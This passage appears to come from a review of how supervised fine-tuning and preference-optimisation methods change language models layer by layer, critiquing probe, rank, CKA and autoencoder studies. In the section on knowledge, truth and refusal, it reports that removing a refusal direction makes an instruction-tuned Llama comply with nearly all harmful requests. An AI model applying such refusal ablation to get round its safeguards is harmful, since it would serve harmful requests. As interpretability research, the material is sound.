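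In the 32-billion-parameter model, which has 64 layers, CKA between base and tuned hidden states stays above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then falls to about 0.94 at the last layer. Zhao and colleagues call this drop sharp, which it is relative to the flat curve before it, but 0.94 is still a high similarity. The distance between the average base vector and the average tuned vector changes more, rising from below 1 in most layers to more than 12 in the last five. Hidden states tend to grow in magnitude with depth, so part of that rise may only reflect their scale.

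This agrees with the late drop in CKA that Li and colleagues found in GPT-2, Qwen and Llama models. It is weaker evidence that the middle layers stayed the same, because CKA can be 0.98 even when directions with little variance have changed substantially.

### A late narrowing that was already there

Zhao and colleagues also measured the effective rank of the dataset-level matrix. In OLMo2-13B, it plateaus at about 0.05 in the middle layers and falls below 0.01 in roughly the last 20% of layers. Effective rank is at least 1 as they define it, so these figures must be fractions of some maximum. If that maximum is the number of texts, 1,000, the matrix has about 50 effective directions in the middle layers and fewer than 10 in the last layers.

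Zhao and colleagues describe this fall as an information bottleneck. Pre-training produced the measured narrowing in the late layers, since the base model narrows in the same layers and by about the same amount as the tuned one. They describe the two as "remarkably synchronized". This is evidence against one of their hypotheses, that supervised fine-tuning forces a model to compress general features from pre-training to make room for the new task.

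It is also a different phenomenon from the token-level compression valley in the middle layers.

The rank can fall in the last layers without texts becoming harder to tell apart, because Zhao and colleagues' formula doesn't subtract the average vector first. A component that all texts share can therefore dominate the result. For example, suppose that 1,000 texts are represented by vectors of length 1, spread evenly around zero over 50 directions. Adding the same vector of length 1.5, perpendicular to those directions, to all of them lowers the effective rank from 50 to about 6 but doesn't change the distances between texts.

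A growing shared component would fit their other results, since the largest singular value climbs above 500 in the same layers. It is also plausible because hidden states near the output have to turn into next-token predictions, and those predictions, averaged over a whole text, probably look much alike from one text to another. Centring the matrix before computing the rank would show how much of the narrowing remains.

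*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) found that tuning raised dimensionality in the later layers, the opposite of a bottleneck. The researchers trained 1,070 models from 12 base models of around 7 billion parameters and measured the intrinsic dimension of sentence vectors for the training data. The base and tuned curves were nearly the same in the lower half of the network, but the tuned models' dimension was clearly higher from a relative depth of 0.6 to the output.

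This doesn't necessarily conflict with the matching curves in OLMo2. Harada and colleagues used text the models had trained on, while Zhao and colleagues used benchmark test sets, and Merchant and colleagues' results suggest that changes would be larger on the training text. The two studies also used different measures, and small new directions can change the intrinsic dimension while hardly affecting the effective rank.

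### Probes, weights and swapped layers

To find out where the model adapts to a task, Zhao and colleagues used the output of each layer to predict the next token. In OLMo2-32B, accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers. It rose over the last 14 to more than 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It then fell to 52% at the final layer, a drop they don't explain.

They take the rise as a sign that task adaptation emerges late. But every decoder, fine-tuned or not, has to produce a next-token prediction by its last layer. If they used the model's own output matrix to read the predictions, as their description suggests, the logit lens's weakness also affects the low early scores.

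The weights changed more near the output as well. In a separate tuning run on OLMo2-13B, the change in the attention matrices was about 0.05 in the early layers and rose after the midpoint to more than 0.10 in the last layer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this rise to a stronger training signal near the output. Across layers, larger weight changes went with lower cosine similarity between base and tuned hidden states (r = −0.79). Both curves bend near the end, so a strong correlation is not surprising. It also doesn't show that a layer's own weight change caused the difference in its hidden states.

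Swapping layers comes closer to a causal test. Zhao and colleagues replaced a block of layers in the base model with the same block from the tuned model, and vice versa. In OLMo2-13B, replacing the first 20% of layers lowered MMLU accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last 20% lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. They interpret these results as an inverted U and say the pattern recurs across datasets and models.

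On 1,000 questions, those three differences would amount to one, two and three answers. Even on the full MMLU test set of about 14,000 questions, the standard error of a single accuracy score is about 0.004. The pattern would be more credible if a similar one appeared in other models, but effects this small can't establish what each part of the network does. The swaps mainly show that layers can be exchanged between the two models with almost no effect on MMLU accuracy.

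### Training only some of the layers

Zhao and colleagues then divided each model into five equal segments and trained LoRA adapters in only some of them. The scores below are for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Each range gives the relative depth of the trained layers.

| Model | LoRA in all layers | Best placement | A poor placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.19 | – | 0.135 (80–100%) |
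| OLMo2-7B | 0.28 | 0.375 (20–40%) | – |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.27 | 0.30 (20–80%) | 0.22 (0–20%) |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.29 | 0.32 (20–60%) | 0.25 (0–20%) |

On GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, the 7-billion-parameter model improved from 0.28 to 0.375, a gain of about five standard errors. The two larger models each gained 0.03, which is less than two standard errors. Those two gains are also the best of several placements, which makes them look larger than they would on a fresh test.

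The best placement also differs in every row. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it is the second fifth of the layers, counting from the input. Zhao and colleagues call this "upper-middle", although it lies entirely in the lower half.

It is also odd that the 32-billion-parameter model's best score was lower than the 7-billion-parameter model's, since a model more than four times as large should do far better at school mathematics. Something in the training or scoring may have lowered the larger models' scores. If so, a better set-up might change the result of the comparison between placements.

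Zhao and colleagues divided the model more finely, though they used a different task. They trained one tenth of OLMo2-13B at a time and tested it on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting implicit hate speech. Accuracy was 0.450 for the first tenth, between 0.469 and 0.477 for the third to the sixth, 0.450 for the seventh, 0.422 for the eighth and 0.382 for the last. They describe the range from 20% to 80% of depth as a broad plateau, but in this experiment the plateau ends at about 60%, and training the eighth tenth, inside their range, gave lower accuracy than training the first, outside it.

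If ToxiGen was scored in the usual way, as a choice between toxic and harmless, all these models also did worse than random guessing. The curve might then reflect how far each placement shifted the model towards one of the two answers.

### From "changes least" to "best place to tune"

The earliest layers change least under full tuning, by both CKA and weight change, but training only the first fifth of the layers gave 0.22 on the 13-billion-parameter model, well below LoRA in all layers. This counts against Zhao and colleagues' argument that the middle layers are the right place to add new information because they are stable. If stability were the reason, training the first fifth should have worked even better than training the middle layers.

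BERT is a counterexample. On MNLI, training only its top few layers was enough for nearly full accuracy, and those were the layers that changed most. How much each layer changes during ordinary tuning shows where gradient descent moved the model, but only training layers selectively can show whether different changes would have worked better.

Training the middle layers also changes the hidden states of the layers above them. The GSM8K results are therefore compatible with a model whose outputs depend on large hidden-state changes near the top, if those changes originate in lower layers.

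The number of trainable weights could also matter. Zhao and colleagues say they kept it nearly constant, but they also say the middle placement used fewer weights than LoRA applied to all layers. They used ranks of 8 and 64. Unless each placement had the same number of trainable weights and its own chosen learning rate, part of the benefit may come from how much the model could change rather than from which layers were trained.

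Harada and colleagues' much larger set of models provides better evidence for the importance of the middle layers. Weight changes again grew towards the output, but their size correlated most strongly with benchmark improvement at a relative depth of about 0.6, and this held across their base models.

This is a correlation. A dataset that teaches a model something useful may produce both larger changes at that depth and higher scores, without the changes causing the scores. Harada and colleagues suggest training only the middle layers as a possible application. Their peak at 0.6 lies outside the 20–40% range that worked best in OLMo2-7B, so both results fall somewhere in the middle of the model, but not at the same layers.

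### Large change or forgetting?

Zhao and colleagues call the top layers the main site of catastrophic forgetting, where new information overwrites old. Their most direct evidence is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which rises if a model gets worse at predicting text. On the prompts of IFEval, a test of instruction following, OLMo2-13B had these values after LoRA training in different places:

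| Layers trained | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.53 |
| 40–80% of depth | 14.54 |
| First 20% | 14.61 |
| Last 20% | 14.65 |
| All layers | 14.70 |

The order is as they predicted, and it was the same on a second benchmark. But the differences are tiny. Training the last fifth raised perplexity by less than 1%, which is not catastrophic, and was only slightly worse than training the first fifth. The table also doesn't show how well each model learned its task, and a model that learned less would usually forget less.

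The layer swaps are more direct evidence against the claim that tuning overwrote knowledge in the layers it changed most. Putting the tuned top fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers into the base model lowered its score on MMLU, a test that includes general knowledge, by only 0.002. If tuning had overwritten that knowledge, the score should have fallen further. Tuning might have done more damage to other kinds of knowledge.

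Undoing the changes made by fine-tuning and checking whether a lost ability returns is a good way to test for forgetting. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, using factual questions that a model must answer from memory. When they fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,920 questions that the base model had consistently got wrong, its test accuracy was 45.0%, compared with between 52% and 59% for models tuned on more familiar facts.

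Restoring the 20% of weights that had changed most to their original values removed more than 90% of the total change and raised accuracy to 54.8%. Accuracy on the training questions also improved, so much of the change to those weights didn't help even with the task the model was tuned on. Restoring 60% of the weights reduced accuracy to below 4% for every training set, so some of the smaller changes were essential.

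In this case, large changes interfered with knowledge that the model still held, because it could answer again once they were removed. Ye and colleagues ranked individual weights by how much they had changed, regardless of layer, so the experiment doesn't show that the damage was near the output. Showing that would require taking a model that has measurably lost an ability through tuning and finding that restoring the top fifth of its layers recovers more of that ability than restoring any other fifth.

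## What preference optimisation changes, layer by layer

Supervised fine-tuning usually changes hidden states most near the output. Preference optimisation normally comes afterwards, so to isolate its effect, researchers have to compare the models from just before and just after this stage. Many studies instead compare a pre-trained model with a finished chat model, which mixes the effects of both stages.

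### Six losses, none of which mentions a layer

DPO starts from a prompt *x*, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. It compares the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, with a frozen copy from before training, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

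The logistic function *σ* maps any number to between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly a change in log-probability affects the loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. Both start at 0, so the loss for each pair starts at log 2, or 0.69. Suppose *β* is 0.1 and training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 25. The loss falls to 0.13, although the preferred answer is now about 150 times less likely than before.

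PPO has no fixed pairs. It maximises a reward for answers that the model generates during training, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

PPO also trains a value function to predict the reward, and an answer counts as good only if its reward exceeds that prediction. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, as *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains. If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, and training makes the first and last more probable. The version in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) keeps a penalty for moving away from the reference model, but its weight can be set to zero.

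KTO takes one answer at a time. It raises the log-ratio of answers labelled good and lowers that of answers labelled bad, and each label can have its own weight.

SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m_w - m_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad m = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y|x)}{|y|}$$

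Here $m_w$ and $m_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected answers, $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens and *γ* is a margin. With *β* = 2 and *γ* = 1, the preferred answer reaches the margin when its average is 0.5 higher than the rejected answer's.

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) adds a preference term to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer, so it can replace both stages:

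$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w|x) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w|x)}{1-p(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{p(y_l|x)}{1-p(y_l|x)}\right)$$

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) defines *p* as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which stops long answers from having tiny odds. The table follows the classification in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026).

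| Method | Judgement it needs | Source of the answers | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | A reward for each answer | The model, during training | Yes |
| GRPO | Rewards for a group of answers | The model, during training | Yes |
| DPO | A preferred and a rejected answer | A fixed dataset | Yes |
| KTO | A good or bad label | A fixed dataset | Yes |
| SimPO | A preferred and a rejected answer | A fixed dataset | No |
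| ORPO | A preferred and a rejected answer | A fixed dataset | No |

All six depend on the model only through the probabilities it gives to answers. If two tuned models assign the same probability as each other to every answer, they have the same loss, even if training changed layer 5 in one and layer 25 in the other. Which layers change depends on the gradients, the starting model and the choice of trainable weights, so one has to measure it.

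### Six methods on three small models

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They applied all six methods to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and to Qwen3-4B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, which have 36 each. They trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers rated by GPT-4, using rank-16 LoRA adapters that changed only the attention matrices.

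The "base" models had already gone through instruction tuning, which for chat models often includes some preference optimisation. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an extra round on a finished chat model.

They then trained a linear probe at every layer to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. For each of 10,000 pairs, they took the last token's hidden state after the preferred answer and subtracted the one after the rejected answer. The probe had to tell this difference vector from its negative. (Their appendix places the reading at the last token of the prompt. In a decoder, that state can't depend on the answer that follows, so every difference would be zero and the probe would score 50%. They must have used the last token of the answer.)

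In most cases the accuracy curve had two humps, one in the early-to-middle layers and one in the middle-to-late layers. The table gives the accuracy at each model's best layer, with the layer number in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra tuning | 84.4% (11) | 89.0% (24) | 76.6% (19) |
| PPO | 84.7% (11) | 89.0% (22) | 76.6% (18) |
| SimPO | 84.6% (11) | 89.1% (24) | 76.6% (18) |
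| DPO | 80.3% (13) | 84.7% (20) | 76.7% (18) |
| ORPO | 78.6% (25) | 85.4% (22) | 76.9% (18) |
| GRPO | 94.6% (13) | 94.8% (20) | 81.8% (19) |
| KTO | 95.8% (24) | 97.0% (25) | 92.2% (22) |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read in all three models. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen, by 4 to 6 points, but not in SmolLM. PPO and SimPO did not change the scores.

Sinha and colleagues explain these results by the form of each loss, but their explanations don't hold up well. They attribute KTO's high scores to a heavier weight on bad answers, but their own settings weight good and bad answers equally, at 1.0. They also suggest that DPO and ORPO do harm because both use pairwise differences in log-probability as a stand-alone classification signal, and they group SimPO with PPO as a method that improves the model iteratively. But SimPO is a pairwise loss on a fixed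 dataset, and it is the closest to DPO of the other five methods. If such losses damaged the representation of preferences, SimPO should have done so too.

### Did the losses cause the differences?

SimPO's scores may be flat only because it hardly changed the model. Its learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, while rates for LoRA are commonly tens or hundreds of times higher. On Llama, even the length of the probe's weight vector hardly changed, from 24.86 before tuning to 24.75 after.

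KTO had the same learning rate, which makes its 11-point gain on Llama surprising. The probe data could account for part of the gain. According to the appendix, each probe used answers from the version of UltraFeedback that matched the training method, and KTO had its own version, with separately labelled answers that might be easier to tell apart. Running the untuned model on those answers would show whether they are, but the results include only one untuned score per model. This doubt applies less to GRPO, which used the same version of the data as PPO and still finished 10 points higher on Llama. However, PPO had a penalty for moving away from the reference model and GRPO did not, so the two runs differed in more than their treatment of rewards.

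The probe scores may be too high for all the methods, though not necessarily by the same amount. Every pair appeared twice in the probe's data, once as the difference vector and once as its negative, and the evaluation used five-fold cross-validation. Unless the folds kept both versions of a pair together, most test vectors were the negatives of training vectors, and a linear probe that has memorised one version also gets the other right.

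Surface features could also help the probe. The last token of an answer can show whether the answer finished normally or hit the 1,024-token limit, and preferred and rejected answers may differ in length. A probe trained only on these features would show how much of the 84% they explain.

Llama's lower probe score after ORPO is weak evidence of what preference optimisation does when it works, because the training left the model barely able to answer questions. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and other skills that a GPT-5.4-mini judge scored out of 10, fell from 6.33 to 2.12. Qwen's fell from 7.35 to 5.41, and SmolLM's hardly changed. ORPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO, so these runs can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the learning rate.

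The probe scores have little to do with answer quality. A probe on the broken Llama still separates preferred from rejected answers with 78.6% accuracy. With KTO the accuracy is 95.8%, but the MT-Bench score is 6.31, about the same as before tuning. Llama's best MT-Bench score, 6.62, came from SimPO, which didn't change the probe's accuracy. With only 80 scored turns per model, a difference of 0.3 could be noise, but there is no sign here that making preferences easier for a probe to read improves behaviour.

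### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

To explain the probe scores, Sinha and colleagues broke the hidden states down into features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state *h* as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad \text{with most } a_j = 0$$

Each dictionary vector $d_j$ is a feature. Researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as French text, whereas a single coordinate of a hidden state usually responds to many unrelated things.

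A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. Each feature has one vector for the untuned model and another for the tuned model. The relative length of the two is

$$\rho_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{untuned}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{tuned}} \rVert}$$

A value near 0 means only the untuned model has the feature, a value near 1 means only the tuned model has it, and 0.5 means both have it at equal strength. The angle between the two vectors shows whether tuning has rotated the feature.

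Every method kept most of the features. In this account, DPO rotated shared features away from the directions that had encoded preferences, ORPO shrank them, and KTO kept them and added useful new ones. PPO and SimPO had similar feature profiles.

The measurements can't support this account, although it sounds plausible. The autoencoders were trained on only 200,000 tokens, when hundreds of millions are more usual. With batches of 2,048 tokens, that is about 98 steps, so training ended before the 100-step learning-rate warm-up was complete. The strongest feature in Llama is numbered 15,132, but the dictionary is described as having 4,096 entries, so the description doesn't match the experiment.

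Depth also gets mixed up with method. Sinha and colleagues trained each autoencoder at the best probe layer for that method, and concluded that preference optimisation makes hidden states harder to reconstruct. In Qwen, the error follows the layer number almost perfectly:

| Layer in Qwen3-4B | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.16 (GRPO) |
| 21 | 0.20 (SimPO) |
| 22 | 0.23 (DPO), 0.26 (ORPO) |
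| 24 | 0.50 (untuned), 0.53 (KTO) |

The untuned model has a higher error than four of the five tuned models, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion. The large errors for KTO and ORPO on Llama come from layers 24 and 25, while the untuned model's error comes from layer 11. Hidden states tend to grow with depth, so the error would probably rise with depth even without tuning.

The crosscoders have the same problem, since the Llama crosscoder for KTO covers layers 23–25 and the one for PPO covers layers 10–12. Around 95% of their features never became active. In 17 of the 18 crosscoders, a feature counted as belonging only to the tuned model if *ρ* was above 0.5, so a vector 1% longer in the tuned model would qualify. The features that supposedly explain KTO's advantage may therefore have existed before tuning, with slightly shorter vectors.

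Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no causal tests. Removing the rotated or weakened features from a tuned model would have tested more directly whether those features affect which answers it chooses.

### DPO as a small change in many layers

An older DPO experiment did include interventions. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, to avoid toxic language. They applied DPO directly to the pre-trained model, so supervised fine-tuning didn't complicate the comparison.

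They first looked for the source of the toxic words. A feed-forward network's output is a sum of fixed value vectors, each with a strength that depends on the hidden state:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here *σ* is the network's non-linear function, and the key vector $k_i$ determines which hidden states activate the value vector $v_i$. Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe for toxicity on the last layer, then searched all the layers for value vectors that point in a similar direction to the probe. The seven they name come from layers 12 to 19, and most promote insults or obscenities.

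Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's hidden states lowered the average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305. Subtracting the probe's direction lowered it to 0.245, and DPO lowered it to 0.208. In each case, the model's perplexity on ordinary text rose from 21.7 to between 23.3 and 23.6.

DPO left the toxic value vectors practically unchanged, and every weight matrix in the tuned model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. But the toxic vectors became much less active, because the hidden states that reached them no longer matched their keys as well. Lee and colleagues describe the change as an offset spread over the layers that lets the model bypass the toxic vectors. They could make the model toxic again by reactivating those vectors.

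Such an offset can work without a bottleneck. Suppose $x \cdot k$ for a toxic vector at layer 19 is 2.0 before tuning, and tuning makes 18 earlier layers each shift the hidden state slightly, lowering this product by 0.1 per layer. The product falls to 0.2, and the vector is almost off. Restoring any one of those layers would raise the product only to 0.3, so a search for a single responsible layer would find nothing remarkable, though the behaviour has clearly changed.

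The toxic vectors sit at particular depths, so the mechanism isn't uniform across the model. Toxicity is also a simple case. Lee and colleagues created the rejected answers by using the toxicity probe to push GPT-2 towards toxic text, so these answers all differed from the preferred ones in much the same way. Choosing the more helpful of two polite answers may require quite different changes.

### Knowledge, truth and refusal after post-training

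Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested whether post-training changes where a model stores factual knowledge. They gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". After four worked examples, the model had to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE". They copied the hidden state from the true statement into the run on the false one, one layer and token position at a time, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE".

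Only patches at the city, the country and the last token worked. The resulting maps of layers and positions were almost the same for the pre-trained model and Meta's post-trained Instruct version, with correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven datasets.

These correlations probably exaggerate the agreement. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so the correlations mainly reflect the strongest locations. At individual points the maps differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Still, if the effective patches had moved several layers up or down, the correlations should have fallen noticeably.

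They also patched hidden states between models. Patching from the pre-trained model into the tuned one nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed. The tuned model can apparently still use the old representations of facts and has added new ones. The direction that separates true from false statements also carried over. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the pre-trained model reached 95.9% accuracy in the Instruct model, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own probe.

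Refusal behaved differently. A refusal direction is the average hidden state for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones. Removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table shows how often the Instruct model refused after Du and colleagues intervened with directions from three versions of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests, direction removed | Harmless requests, direction added |
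|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Model with supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Pre-trained model | 95% | 8% |

The pre-trained model's refusal direction hardly works in the Instruct model, so post-training has changed how the model represents refusal. But supervised fine-tuning alone can apparently produce most of this change. It raised refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 99%, and the refusal direction found after this stage transfers fairly well to the Instruct model.

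The last two tuned models differ in more than preference optimisation. The supervised one, Ai2's Tülu 3, starts from the same pre-trained Llama as Meta's Instruct model but uses Ai2's data, and Meta didn't build Instruct from it. The 36% in the table may come from different training examples just as easily as from preference optimisation.

### Effective rank after each stage

The full Tülu sequence allows a stage-by-stage comparison because each model is the starting point for the next. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) follows Tülu-3.1-8B through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.

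One study measured the effective rank of a matrix containing the final-layer, last-token hidden state of each text in a dataset. It centred the data, which removes any large component that all texts share. The effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning, rose further during DPO and fell during reinforcement learning.

Their explanation for DPO starts from its loss. If *a* and *b* are the scaled log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, then

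$$-\log\sigma(a-b) = -\log\frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b}$$

The right-hand side has the form of a contrastive loss with one negative example. Image models that learn to tell matching pictures from non-matching ones use similar losses, and their representations also spread over more directions during training. The parallel is reasonable, although contrastive image losses usually compare the representations themselves, while DPO compares only the probabilities of answers. The argument should also apply to the pairwise loss in SimPO, so SimPO would be a useful test of it.

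As the rank fell during reinforcement learning, the model's answers became less varied. After 2,400 steps, the model did better than its DPO starting point on a set of competition problems when each had 16 attempts per problem, but worse when each had 256. Li, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that training narrowed the model's search for solutions. They describe their results as mostly correlational. The stage-by-stage pattern also comes from a single model, so it could depend on Ai2's data as much as on the training methods.

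A higher effective rank does not necessarily make preferences easier to read. DPO raised the effective rank in Tülu but lowered the probe's accuracy in Sinha and colleagues' Llama and Qwen models. These results are compatible because new directions may encode differences between texts that are unrelated to which answer people prefer.

A low rank also doesn't mean that the remaining directions are useless. In a test on pre-trained models, Li, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the 10 directions with the most variance, and the accuracy of OLMo-2-7B on science questions fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. When they removed only those 10 directions, accuracy was 96.6%. The highest-variance directions were almost irrelevant to this task, so a change in effective rank is a poor guide to what the model can still do.

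### Has anyone seen a bottleneck move?

None of these studies shows that preference optimisation moves a bottleneck. Showing that would require measuring the depth profile in the same way before and after training, and finding its narrowest point at a different depth.

The closest candidate is the jump in Llama's best probe layer from 11 to 24 after KTO and to 25 after ORPO, or from about 40% to almost 90% of the model's depth. But the curve has two peaks, and the best layer is the location of the higher one. Suppose the peaks were 84.4% at layer 11 and 84.0% at layer 24 before tuning, and 95.0% and 95.8% at the same layers afterwards. The best layer would jump by 13 layers, although neither peak had moved.

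The reported best layer is also inconsistent. In Sinha and colleagues' probe results, the best layer for SmolLM with KTO is 22, but in their autoencoder results, which are supposed to use the same layer, it is 19, the same as before tuning. For Qwen with SimPO, the two figures are 24 and 21. These three-layer differences are as large as most of the shifts they report in those two models.

Preferences are easiest to read at a peak, so a peak is the opposite of a bottleneck. If these models have a readability bottleneck, it's the dip between the peaks. Sinha and colleagues give exact scores only for the peaks and don't examine whether the dip moved or deepened.

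Measurements of effective rank can't answer the question yet either. Li, Agrawal and colleagues measured it at intermediate layers during pre-training, but their results for supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning cover only the last layer. The last layer may use more directions whether a bottleneck in an earlier layer stays in place, moves or disappears.

Chaudhury's claim that preference tuning acts through layer 8 of a 16-layer model is based on a transfer from the tuned model to the base model. There is no matching profile from before tuning, so the result couldn't show a shift between layers even if it were sound.

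Du and colleagues have the best before-and-after evidence from interventions. They mapped where patching changes a model's true-or-false answer, and the maps hardly changed after post-training. This counts against the idea that post-training as a whole relocates much factual knowledge. None of these studies maps preferences in the same way before and after preference optimisation.

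## Whether the findings hold across architectures, sizes and training regimes

Most results so far come from one to five models, and studies that seem to agree have often measured different things. Supporting a general claim about depth requires applying the same measure to the same token positions and kind of text, at matching relative depths in models from several families. It also requires multiple training seeds and kinds of training. In Merchant and colleagues' work on BERT, the layers that changed depended on the task, so a study of a single task could have reported that task's pattern as the general rule.

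### Change towards the output in 15 models

*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) comes closest to meeting these conditions, with 240 training runs on 15 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the runs used nine small models: three encoders (BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa), four decoders (Pythia-160m, OPT-125m, GPT-2 Medium and CodeGen-350M), and two models that use recurrence instead of attention (Mamba and RWKV). The other six are larger versions of Pythia and OPT.

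Billa trained each of the nine models on Wikipedia sentences with four or five objectives. One was the model's own pre-training task, such as predicting the next token. Another was SimCSE, which runs each sentence through the model twice with different random dropout, then pulls the two vectors together and pushes them away from the vectors of other sentences. A third, Barlow Twins, also uses two versions of each sentence, but trains each coordinate to match across the two and different coordinates to be uncorrelated.

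For 290 fixed inputs, Billa averaged the hidden states over tokens at seven relative depths and computed the Procrustes distance between the original and tuned models at each depth. This distance is the square root of the one described earlier, so its maximum is about 1.41. Billa then summarised the seven distances by the slope of a straight line through them. A positive slope means that the change tends to increase towards the output.

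The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training. The exception, a CodeGen run with Barlow Twins, was nearly flat at −0.03. CKA gave the same sign as the slope in every run. The pattern also appears in Mamba and RWKV, so it can't depend on attention.

The 190 runs are not fully independent, because they cover 38 combinations of model and objective, each trained in five ways. One of the five freezes the bottom half of the layers, which practically guarantees a positive slope. Another uses lower learning rates for lower layers, and in a 24-layer model the bottom layer's rate is 31% of the top layer's. The fairest test is the 38 runs that trained all the weights at one learning rate, and the slope was positive in all of them.

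A profile can have a positive slope without rising steadily. When Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, the distance was 0.13 at 10% depth, 1.18 at 40% and 0.57 at the last layer. The slope is 0.418 only because the first value is so low. Billa describes all 189 profiles as monotonic or nearly so, but this model changed about twice as much in the middle as at the output.

Slopes also tended to be steeper for objectives that differ more from pre-training. Billa measured this distance before any training by comparing the gradients that two objectives produce at the last layer. The rank correlation between distance and slope was positive in eight of nine models (p ≈ 0.039). This evidence is modest because each correlation rests on only four or five objectives, one of which has a distance of zero by definition.

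### Equal steps at every layer

Later layers might change more simply because training moves their weights further. To test this, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every training step to the same fraction of the size of its weights:

$$\Delta W_l \;\leftarrow\; \tau\, \frac{\lVert W_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta W_l \rVert}\, \Delta W_l, \qquad \tau = 0.001$$

A layer whose weights have a norm of 50 then moves by 0.05 at each step, and one with a norm of 80 moves by 0.08. The direction of the update stays the same.

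Billa applied this equal-step control to transformers with two kinds of layer. In a sequential block, the usual design, attention writes to the residual stream first and the feed-forward network reads the result. In a parallel block, both parts read the same input and the layer adds both outputs at once:

$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}\left(\text{LN}(x^{l-1})\right) + \text{FFN}\left(\text{LN}(x^{l-1})\right)$$

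The table gives the slope under standard training, followed by the slope under the control.

| Model | Block | Pre-training objective | SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | 0.265 → 0.238 | 0.546 → 0.668 |
| OPT-125m | Sequential | 0.208 → 0.296 | 0.332 → −0.233 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Sequential | 0.513 → 0.605 | 0.849 → −0.006 |
| Pythia-160m | Parallel | 0.131 → 0.000 | 0.418 → −0.106 |
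| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | 0.272 → 0.160 | 0.397 → −0.146 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | 0.219 → 0.099 | – |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | 0.174 → 0.265 | – |

Small models with sequential blocks kept their slope on the pre-training objective, whereas Pythia-160m lost its slope completely and CodeGen lost about 40%. With SimCSE, only BERT kept a positive slope. Billa's explanation is that SimCSE gives the early layers of a decoder almost no gradient, and the control then enlarges these tiny updates until they are mostly noise. If so, a lost slope may show only that the control disrupted the early layers.

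Among the larger models, Pythia's slope exceeds OPT's by 0.166, whereas among the small ones OPT's was 0.296 higher. Billa calls this a narrowing of the difference between block types. With one run per model at the larger size, it could also mean that block type was never the cause. The two small parallel models also share rotary position embeddings, while BERT, OPT and GPT-2 learn a vector for each position. Billa rightly says that a causal claim would need models that differ only in block type.

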